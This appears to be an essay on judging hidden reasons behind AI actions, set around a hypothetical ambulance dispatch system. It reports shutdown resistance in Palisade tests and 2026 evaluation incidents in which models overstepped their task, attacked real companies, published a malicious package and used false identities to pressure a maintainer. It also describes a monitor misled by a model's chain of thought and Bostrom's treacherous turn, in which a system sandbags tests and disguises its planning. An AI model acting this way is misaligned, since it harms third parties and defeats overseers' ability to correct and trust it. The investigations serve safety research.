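Most networks have no such layer, so engineers have to use methods called interpretability to find out what the numbers inside them represent. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and their levels of activity on a given input are called activations. In one common method, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether there is a fire nearby. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the fire, but the network may not have used that information to make its decision.

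Other methods are meant to break the activations into more meaningful parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes using a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a long list. Engineers can then look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. They test it by switching parts off or changing their activity and checking whether the output changes. This comes closer to showing what the network uses, although other parts sometimes take over when engineers switch one off.

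A natural language autoencoder compresses a system's activations into a paragraph of ordinary language from which it can rebuild them. An engineer could apply one to the dispatch system at the moment of the hold and perhaps read that the system was predicting casualties at a theatre. This is attractive because the reading does not depend on what the system reports.

But Anthropic, which used these autoencoders in its incident assessment, warns that they can confabulate, that is, produce content that was not in the activations. If the activations represented only that the theatre was full, the autoencoder might add the casualties to the paragraph because they make a more natural story. Readers cannot tell from the paragraph alone which part is invented.

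Anthropic therefore compares the results with those of another tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. The lens only scores single words, so its output cannot be an invented story. If the paragraph mentions a fire and the lens also gives "fire" a high score, Anthropic treats the agreement as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded the idea. Even then, the network may have encoded it without acting on it.

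### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because a scanner measures so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance. Engineers can be misled in the same way if they check 2,000 internal measurements for a link with later fires. If each measurement has a 5 per cent chance of showing a link by accident, about 100 will appear to predict fires.

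*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its simplest demonstration, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT whose internal numbers were all random, so it had learned nothing. They found activity that matched whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict a review's tone from the activations with some success.

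The chance matches would disappear if the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The probe is a harder problem, because its success need not be a fluke. A random network scrambles the sentences but keeps some of the information in them, so "wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn the difference. Its success therefore reflects information in the reviews, not anything the network has learned. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on the network.

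These results show that a method can have a high false-reason chance, but not that its explanation of a trained network is wrong. Engineers can find out how much to discount the explanation by applying the same method to randomised versions of the network. If the effect in the real network is stronger than in all of 20 randomised ones, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21. The paper recommends such comparisons and notes that they can take little compute, since many need no retraining.

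Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Suppose the dispatch network has two routes to "hold", either of which is enough to produce it. One starts from the rota, and the other starts from a forecast that the caller will occupy the crew for hours. If engineers switch off only one route, the ambulance still stays where it is, and they may conclude that the route didn't matter. If they instead look for a route that can produce a hold by itself, one team may report an innocent error in the rota and another a preference for quick jobs. Both reports would be incomplete, and the difference between them matters a great deal to the city.

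*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always help, because many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers have selected for simplicity and accuracy. More varied interventions are more useful. In the example, engineers could switch off both routes together, then restore each in turn. They can do this because, unlike researchers studying brains, they have complete access to the network they are studying.

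The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting how much a probe can learn, are already statistical remedies. This is its response to the possible objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper also accepts that researchers may explore freely when they are only looking for ideas to test later. An accident inquiry could likewise use a doubtful reading to suggest which building to inspect, but it should be more careful about using one to conclude what the system was trying to do.

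### How much of a network people can read

Researchers long doubted that individual neurons had clear meanings. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated ideas into a single neuron. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, published an essay arguing that it was largely mistaken. He now thinks the neuron detects V-shaped outlines, which cats' faces and car fronts share. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and gain related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

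The Hindustan Times reports his figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, and thezvi quotes his figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer one, in *I Can See Everything*. A "pole" is one of the two directions in which a neuron's activity can move.

| Model and date of study | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons he could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
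| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

As thezvi warns, the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the things counted all differ. With a sample of 500, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance is a minor worry. The result depends much more on what counts as one meaning. If "do it yourself" belongs with "iy", someone determined to find a single meaning could probably group a lot of things together. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and promises a technical paper.

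Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

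Engineers can understand each neuron in a model and still miss what the neurons do together, just as someone can know every word in a tenancy agreement and miss that two clauses, ten pages apart, let the landlord keep the deposit. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of neurons. If engineers have a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of ten neurons, and their mistakes are unrelated, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of being right about all ten.

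Cammarata answers that the mistakes are related. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each correct answer limits what the others can be, and thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. Other work also suggests that engineers can follow combinations of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that a description based on neurons can be as compact as one based on sparse autoencoder features, and they use neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours.

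*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that a day's work is often enough to understand an isolated circuit fully, but that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret. An inquiry into one hold might need to understand only the circuit that produced it. If Cammarata's findings stand, they would improve the chances of finding that circuit and naming its parts. Nanda's objection is stronger when somebody wants to rule something out.

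### Finding no bad motive

Suppose the engineers inspect the dispatch network and find no sign that it was maximising the number of calls answered, and the city wants to announce that the system had no bad motive. This is the no-reason-seen inference applied to a bad reason instead of a good one, so it has to meet the same access condition. The engineers need grounds for believing they would probably have found a bad motive if there had been one.

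If a network is too complicated for people to understand, a failed search for a bad motive is weaker evidence, and so is a failed search for a good reason. The two may not be equally weakened, since a methodical search for one known target is easier than a search for any reason at all. People who defend a system sometimes cite its complexity only to dismiss a failed search for a good reason, and still treat a failed search for a bad motive as reassuring.

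A high percentage of readable neurons does not by itself meet the condition. If 3 per cent of a million neurons are unreadable, that leaves 30,000, and a preference for quick jobs might need far fewer. The preference could also arise from neurons that each have an innocent meaning, such as "length of job" and "end of shift". *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If he is right, engineers may be unable to estimate what they are missing just by studying what they can see.

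The city could estimate by experiment how often an examination would detect a bad aim. It could train twenty copies of the system to maximise calls answered and twenty to save lives, then ask engineers who don't know which is which to examine them. Suppose the engineers find the bad aim in 12 of the first twenty and never report it in the others. If the city was already 90 per cent sure that its own system aimed to save lives, an examination that found nothing should make it about 96 per cent sure. If the engineers had found the bad aim in only two of the first twenty, the same result should make the city only about 91 per cent sure, so the examination would have added little. These figures would be too high if deliberately planted aims are easier to find than aims that develop by accident.

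A suspicious finding can also mislead. A dispatch network has to track how long jobs take, so a neuron that represents long jobs is not evidence of a bad goal. To show that the system held the ambulance back for shorter jobs, the engineers would have to change that neuron's activity and see whether the system then sent the ambulance.

### From the cause to the justification

Even a complete and faithful account of what caused an action may not settle whether the action was justified. Stopping for the cyclist was clearly right, yet a faithful account of the planner would show that it had chosen to drive on. Anyone who judged the stop by the planner's reasoning would have condemned a good action. It would also have been a mistake to trust the planner because of the stop, since its choice to drive on was dangerous.

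The phantom vehicle resembles the false fire report that objectivists and perspectivists disagree about. Even a perspectivist would want to know whether the planner's information supported the belief that a vehicle was there, and CW-Net's scores do not establish that.

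## What investigators found after harmful AI actions

In 2026 several AI models acted against real people and companies during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody suggested that some hidden benefit had made these acts right, as it might have in the ambulance case. But the models had reasoned in their chains of thought that nobody could get hurt because the targets were part of a simulation. Investigators had to find out whether the models had acted on that reason and whether the evidence the models had seen supported it. A perspectivist might excuse a model that reasonably believed it was attacking a simulation.

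### Anthropic's first reading

The first inquiry concerned "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its models that the network was simulated and had no internet access, but the network did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used one company's credentials to enter that company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated firm's system and stopped when it identified the firm as real.

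Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) largely accepted the reason the models had given. It said they had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It attributed the incidents more to operational failures than to the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims and conduct fit what people intend. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 went. The model wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable, but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026.

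The LessWrong forum post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that people need to think more carefully about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. By the end of August, Anthropic was less sure of its initial interpretation. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as writing that the models "may have interpreted" the evidence in a way that let them keep their belief.

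In September Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It had read those statements in July, and by September it had also run experiments on them.

### Replaying the record

In resampling, investigators rerun a language model from a chosen point in the recorded episode. They usually do this many times, because the model's output varies, and count how often it takes the same action. They then edit the record, for instance by adding evidence that a website is genuine, rerun the model and count again. If the model acted because it thought the website was fake, the added evidence should make it take that action less often.

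Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the record, and asked whether a real or a simulated system had produced it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

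Some of this gap may be reasonable. The copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and an agent with good grounds to expect a simulation should demand stronger evidence that it isn't in one. But a careful agent would then have looked for that evidence, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

The replays were stronger evidence against the first reading. The investigators went back to just before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test network stayed at about 45 per cent.

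This suggests that the belief in a simulation was not what kept the model going, but it is not decisive. A model that writes that a target might be real may still think a simulation is more likely. A driver who sees a shape in the road, thinks it is probably a bag but possibly a child, and drives on is reckless, even though they don't believe they are about to hit a child. Anthropic made two charges against the model, recklessness and biased reasoning.

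When the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never carried on with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Its belief about the setting therefore had some influence on what it did, but almost any remaining doubt seems to have been enough for it to continue.

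The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

Investigators also questioned the model at different points in the episode. Shortly after it committed to the plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Almost none did by the time it published the package, although it had seen much more of the real internet. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent.

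The model's explanation also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself built on a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50 per cent when it could not. It would have done better without the explanation, which is the danger when a system has a high false-reason chance.

Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos 5 had lied. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its interpretability tools gave only weak hints of unstated doubt. It could not find a single cause in the model's training. Anthropic relied on other language models to grade most of the results. Its replays began partway through the episode, so the model's earlier misconduct may have encouraged more. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

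Most of these doubts don't undermine the verdict, because it mainly concerns how the model handled evidence and risk. The verdict is also somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, conduct its own investigation.

### Other models, other verdicts

Resampling led investigators to milder conclusions about the other models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. The table gives the results of replaying both Opus 4.7's attack and the moment when the research model recognised a real firm.

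| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Details changed to make the firm look fictitious | 100% |
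| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the firm was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to evidence about whether it had permission, but not evidence about whether the situation was real. It therefore probably acted because it thought it had permission. That helps explain the attack, but it was still a bad reason. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When investigators asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had none.

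In July, Anthropic had given the research model credit for stopping by itself, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The replays also cast doubt on that credit, because the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Its earlier good conduct may have been luck. A single action, whether reassuring or puzzling, can be a poor guide to what a system usually does.

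Other evidence was more favorable to the research model. When the investigators gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started from the point where it found that its original target had gone offline. In a fourth incident, which the company found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the set-up prevented it. Anthropic is less worried about that case, though it has not studied it as closely.

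### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models in July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

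AISI initially wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The agent's reasoning gave some support to both possibilities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent thought it likely that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real". But the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

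In some runs, a mistake in the test's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But AISI notes that this does not fully explain what happened, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the episode from the point when the agent was about to submit the code. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software occasionally replaces the record with a summary. The researchers removed misleading terms such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise and that the task never mentioned it.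 They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and simulated the websites so that the model could not harm anyone.

Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

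This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original plan. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had received, while most of the clarifications were scattered through a long summary. It may also matter that the UK agent had already begun its attack. Both explanations would fit Anthropic's suspicion that the model tends to continue what it has started.

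Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. However, the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

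Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task influences what it accepts as true. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Other Anthropic models, including less capable ones, used bad arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain Mythos 5's use of them.

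All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and researchers may be less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. The change over time is better evidence. As Mythos 5 continued the attack, it claimed more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those 25 replays. It judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only one.

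Anthropic made its own assessment of the UK incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. But the comparison suggests that the situation alone did not produce the attack.

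Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. None of the other six did so in more than 8 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether this suspicion explained the improvement.

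Some models stopped for reasons that were not reassuring. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. An observer who saw only that both had stopped could not have known that their reasons differed.

### The dispute over shutdown

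In 2025, a dispute arose over tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, sometimes even when the instructions told them to allow it. To many people this looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

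Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, proposed a milder explanation. The models had been told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but the instructions did not make clear which mattered more. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This change would presumably have removed confusion about priorities but not a wish to survive.

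The milder reading gained support, but the question stayed open. Palisade later tried clearer instructions of its own, and some models still interfered with shutdown in some set-ups. Even where ambiguity explains the conduct, it only partly excuses it, because an assistant that is unsure whether it may disable an off switch could leave the switch alone.

In both inquiries, investigators changed one possible cause and checked whether the behaviour changed. Making the instructions clearer ended the resistance to shutdown, which suggested that ambiguity had caused it. Mythos 5 continued its attacks even when it had clearer facts, so an honest mistake seemed less likely.

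But an explicit prohibition did stop Mythos 5 in 22 of the 25 UK replays, so someone could argue that it, too, had merely lacked clear instructions. AISI admits it had not specifically told the agent to avoid deceiving people, because nobody had thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The reply has to be partly moral. An agent may reasonably need to know which of two conflicting instructions from its operator comes first, but it should not need a special rule against deceiving a stranger who has nothing to do with the task. Replays can show what would have changed an agent's conduct, but people still have to decide what the agent should have understood without being told.

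### The warning from ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned against reading too much into striking behaviour. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

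Ape language research shows why controls matter. A chimpanzee called Washoe once made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. After studying recordings, he concluded that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

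One reply to the warning is that an anecdote can show that something is possible. If a model has deceived a stranger once, developers know they need to guard against it, whatever its motives were. That is a fair reason to report such cases, but a single case does not show how common the behaviour is or why it happened.

Another reply is that words such as "motivated" can describe a pattern, such as a tendency to accept weak arguments when they favour finishing the task, without implying a human inner life. Researchers can test whether a model has this tendency. Anthropic wrote of "motivated reasoning" in August and mostly of "biased reasoning" in September, which implies less about what drives the model.

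The 2026 inquiries avoid some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe, because they compared edited records with unedited ones, tested several models and counted results over many replays. But both rely heavily on what models write about themselves, and on other models to classify it. Järviniemi and colleagues also concede that their evidence about the cause of the bad reasoning is indirect, because they lack information about how the models were trained.

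### What changed the investigators' minds

None of these investigators reached their verdict by inferring that the AI had no good reason because they could see none. They already had a possible reason or motive to test, such as a belief in a simulation, permission from a company or a wish to avoid shutdown. Once they could rerun the episode with one thing changed, some judged the AI more harshly and others more leniently. AISI moved from suspended judgement to an unfavourable verdict on Mythos 5, and investigators in the shutdown dispute moved towards a more innocent explanation.

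The cases therefore support the first view less than they might seem to. They show that investigators can expose a bad reason when a system states one, which is easier than establishing that no good reason exists. They also give little reason to wait indefinitely. AISI's early caution was sensible, but within three months its researchers had found evidence that changed their assessment.

A city could use the method if it had kept a full record of the night. It could replay the hold with the rota corrected, or with a call that would take less time, and see whether the system still kept the ambulance back. The replays would test whether the rota error or a preference for quick jobs explained the hold, but they would not show whether there had been a fire.

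### A selected set of cases

The investigated incidents came to light because they were harmful or because somebody was searching for harm, so they are not a random sample of puzzling AI actions. An odd decision that turned out well would rarely have led to an inquiry. Nobody found a good reason for any of these attacks, but that is weak evidence about how often puzzling AI actions have good reasons.

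How common such behaviour appears also depends on which runs people count. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, most of them unrelated to attacks on real systems. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, but those runs combined a hard task, open internet access and disabled safety filters. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary use.

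To estimate the prior odds that a baffling action was justified, investigators would need to choose baffling actions at random, including those that harmed nobody, and examine them all with the same care. Anthropic and AISI were trying to explain particular failures and did not attempt this.

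## What to do while the question is open

While the city investigates the last hold, somebody has to decide whether to let the dispatch system keep holding ambulances. Critics of skeptical theism say that people who suspend judgement about hidden reasons cannot sensibly make this kind of decision.

### The charge of paralysis

In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy imagine a bystander who could stop a murderous attack on a child without personal sacrifice. A skeptical theist thinks it not unlikely that some unknown good justifies God in letting the attack happen. By the same reasoning, it is not unlikely that some unknown good would justify the bystander in letting it happen. Standing by for that reason would be appalling, but Almeida and Oppy do not see how anyone who takes the thought seriously can still hold that the bystander must step in.

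They add that in everyday moral reasoning, people also infer that there is no reason against an action because they see none. The bystander has a strong reason to stop the attack, sees no reason not to, concludes that there is none, and acts. If human limits undermine this inference about God, they should undermine it here too. Doubt about unknown goods is therefore either too weak to answer Rowe or strong enough to undermine ordinary moral decisions.

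The philosopher Scott Sehon, whom Danaher quotes, argues that a theist who believes God has good reasons for so much suffering should have no idea when to allow suffering and should be unwilling to judge what anyone else does. If the same reasoning applied to the ambulance hold, a dispatcher who could cancel it with one keystroke would have no firm reason to do so, and the city could not blame the dispatcher for either choice.

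### The alien doctor

Maitzen's *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism* supports the charge with a story that philosophers now call the alien doctor. A man who knows nothing of modern medicine walks into a jungle field hospital and sees a stranger about to cut open his wife. It looks like murder, but he has heard of oddly dressed magicians who save dying people by cutting them open, and he knows that he could not tell such a rescue from an attack. He has no time to ask. Maitzen thinks the man may attack the surgeon but has no duty to, because he has good reason to doubt his own understanding. If people understand good and evil as poorly as the man understands surgery, they too may prevent horrors but have no duty to, whereas ordinary morality requires them to.

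In *Skeptical Theism and the “Too Much Skepticism” Objection*, Rea calls the comparison unfair. The man knows less about surgery than most schoolchildren, while skeptical theists say only that the goods people know of may not be representative, and they can still know a good deal about right and wrong. Rea also argues that people's obligations depend partly on what they know, as God's depend on what God knows. Learning more facts might change the bystander's duty, but that is no reason to be less confident about what to do without them.

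Rea's point about obligations is the better of the two, since Maitzen's story needs only a serious possibility that stepping in will kill the patient. But the point is limited, because people also know things about their own ignorance. A nurse who knows that one bottle in three is mislabeled should hesitate even if the label in front of her looks fine. A dispatcher who knows that two in three puzzling holds turn out to be justified is in a similar position.

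Tucker (2023), in *Reconsidering the Alien Doctor Analogy*, thinks that Maitzen and Rea are both wrong, and that the story understates the problem for skeptical theists. Tucker thinks that whenever skeptical theists could prevent an evil that looks pointless, they should be convinced by a "God-Knows-Best Argument", whose conclusion is always that they should not intervene. The man in the hospital is unsure whether he is watching a surgeon, while a theist is sure that God has good reasons for whatever he permits.

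But an all-powerful God could also stop the rescuer, so if a rescue succeeds, God has permitted that too. Trust in God's judgement therefore does not clearly favour standing by. God may also permit harm in order to leave the matter to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a parent who lets a child risk a bad mark so that the child can learn responsibility. The benefit comes from having the choice, so the child does not defeat the parent's purpose by doing the homework.

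A dispatcher who relies on "the system knows best" cannot use either reply. Cancelling the hold could defeat the system's purpose, because the system has no other ambulance to send to the fire. The argument fails against the dispatcher simply because nobody has grounds for believing that the system has a good reason for every hold.

### Replies for people without divine commands

Bergmann and Rea answered Almeida and Oppy by pointing out that theists believe God has told people how to behave. A believer can know about a command to prevent harm while knowing little about good and evil in general. Maitzen objects that believers must judge God's purposes to decide which commands are genuine and still apply. Leviticus forbids wearing linen and wool together, and those who ignore this assume God doesn't mind. On the skeptical view, God might also have a good reason to mislead people about his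 commands. Rea replies that scripture and the tradition of commentary on it may still be reliable guides.

The dispatcher has only the ambulance service's rules, but for this purpose they may be better. If they require the nearest free ambulance to go to a patient with chest pain unless there is a known greater emergency, the dispatcher can follow them without estimating the value of unknown benefits. If the wording is unclear, the dispatcher can ask the people who wrote it. But the rules will sometimes be wrong when the system is right, so the city still has to decide how much authority to give the rules.

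Another reply does not rely on commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard-Snyder argues that any paralysis comes from a person's moral theory, not from skeptical theism. On some moral theories, duties depend on facts that people usually cannot know, such as all the consequences of an act. People who accept such a theory should doubt their duties whether or not they are skeptical theists. On other theories, people can usually know the relevant facts, so doubt about hidden goods does not give them reason to doubt their duties.

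This defence does not depend on believing in God, so an observer of an AI can use it too, but it only identifies the source of the doubt. A dispatcher who thinks consequences matter still has to decide whether to send the ambulance. Rea's claim about knowledge is more useful, and has an odd result here. If obligations depend on what an agent knows, the system could be right to hold the ambulance because of a fire that only it has detected, and the dispatcher, who does not know about the fire, could also be right to send the ambulance.

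### Danaher and the treacherous turn

Hidden reasons are also a problem when a system behaves well. Danaher found a version of the skeptical theists' argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. Bostrom argues that the first such machine could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would probably lead a machine to seek resources, including those people need to live.

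Critics suggested testing the machine in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only if it proved safe. Bostrom answered that a machine with hostile aims might realise that people were testing it and behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. He called this the "treacherous turn". The machine might also fail tests on purpose to seem harmless. If its makers monitored its internal workings, it might disguise its planning. It might accept being shut down if it predicted that its makers would then build a successor with similar goals.

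Bostrom argues that we can't infer safe aims from an AI's safe conduct, much as skeptical theists argue that we can't infer, as Rowe does, that evil is pointless because it seems pointless. Both arguments appeal to the limits of human understanding and the long-term plans of a superior mind. Danaher suspects that Bostrom's doubt creates problems as large as those of skeptical theism, because if a machine can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz.

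Danaher draws two opposed conclusions. The first is that developers should continue with cautious testing, though AI may still be dangerous. The argument for this is a reductio, which rejects an idea because it leads to absurd results. Engineers constantly and successfully predict what a machine will do from its past behaviour. Giving that up because a machine might be deceiving them resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody lets affect their plans.

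The second conclusion is that Bostrom is right but does not go far enough. The possibilities people can imagine may be a tiny, unrepresentative share of those open to a superior mind. In that case, people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has made the treacherous turn. The benefits of AI would not be a reason to continue, since short-term benefits might be part of a harmful long-term plan. Danaher adds that doubt may be more reasonable here than in religion. If God made everything, everything people observe is evidence about God, but a few tests in a closed environment reveal much less about a machine.

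He declines to choose between these arguments and asks how likely a possibility has to be before it should be taken seriously. The comparison with Hume seems weaker now than in 2015. The sun does not behave differently when somebody is watching, but some models in the UK tests suspected they were being tested, and researchers could not rule out that this explained their better conduct. Still, the bare possibility of deception does not justify shutting down all research.

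The value of a behavioural test, like that of an examination of a system's internal activity, depends on how often a system with bad aims would pass. If nearly all such systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass should barely raise anyone's confidence.

### Doubt in both directions

Someone who excuses a puzzling hold because the system may have had a hidden good reason should also accept that its sensible-looking decisions may have had hidden bad reasons behind them. Maitzen mentions the same problem for theists. People who understand too little to doubt God's goodness because of suffering also understand too little to infer it from sudden cures and averted disasters.

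The city can still count how many patients survived, whatever the system's reasons were. But while it refuses to infer bad aims from the deaths, it has less reason to infer good aims from the survivals.

The doubt also affects whether people can trust what the system tells them. Wielenberg argues that unexplained evil and past deception undermine God's word about the future. The closest parallel for an AI system arises at the moment of decision. If the system reports that it is holding the ambulance because a fire will probably break out within twenty minutes, the dispatcher cannot check for the fire because it hasn't started.

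An opaque system with no record of deception is in a better position than Wielenberg's God, and the city can check its old forecasts against what happened. The city should separately check the forecasts the system gave to defend harmful-looking holds, because a system could be routinely accurate about traffic and rain and still be unreliable when justifying a hold.

### A rule for stopping a system

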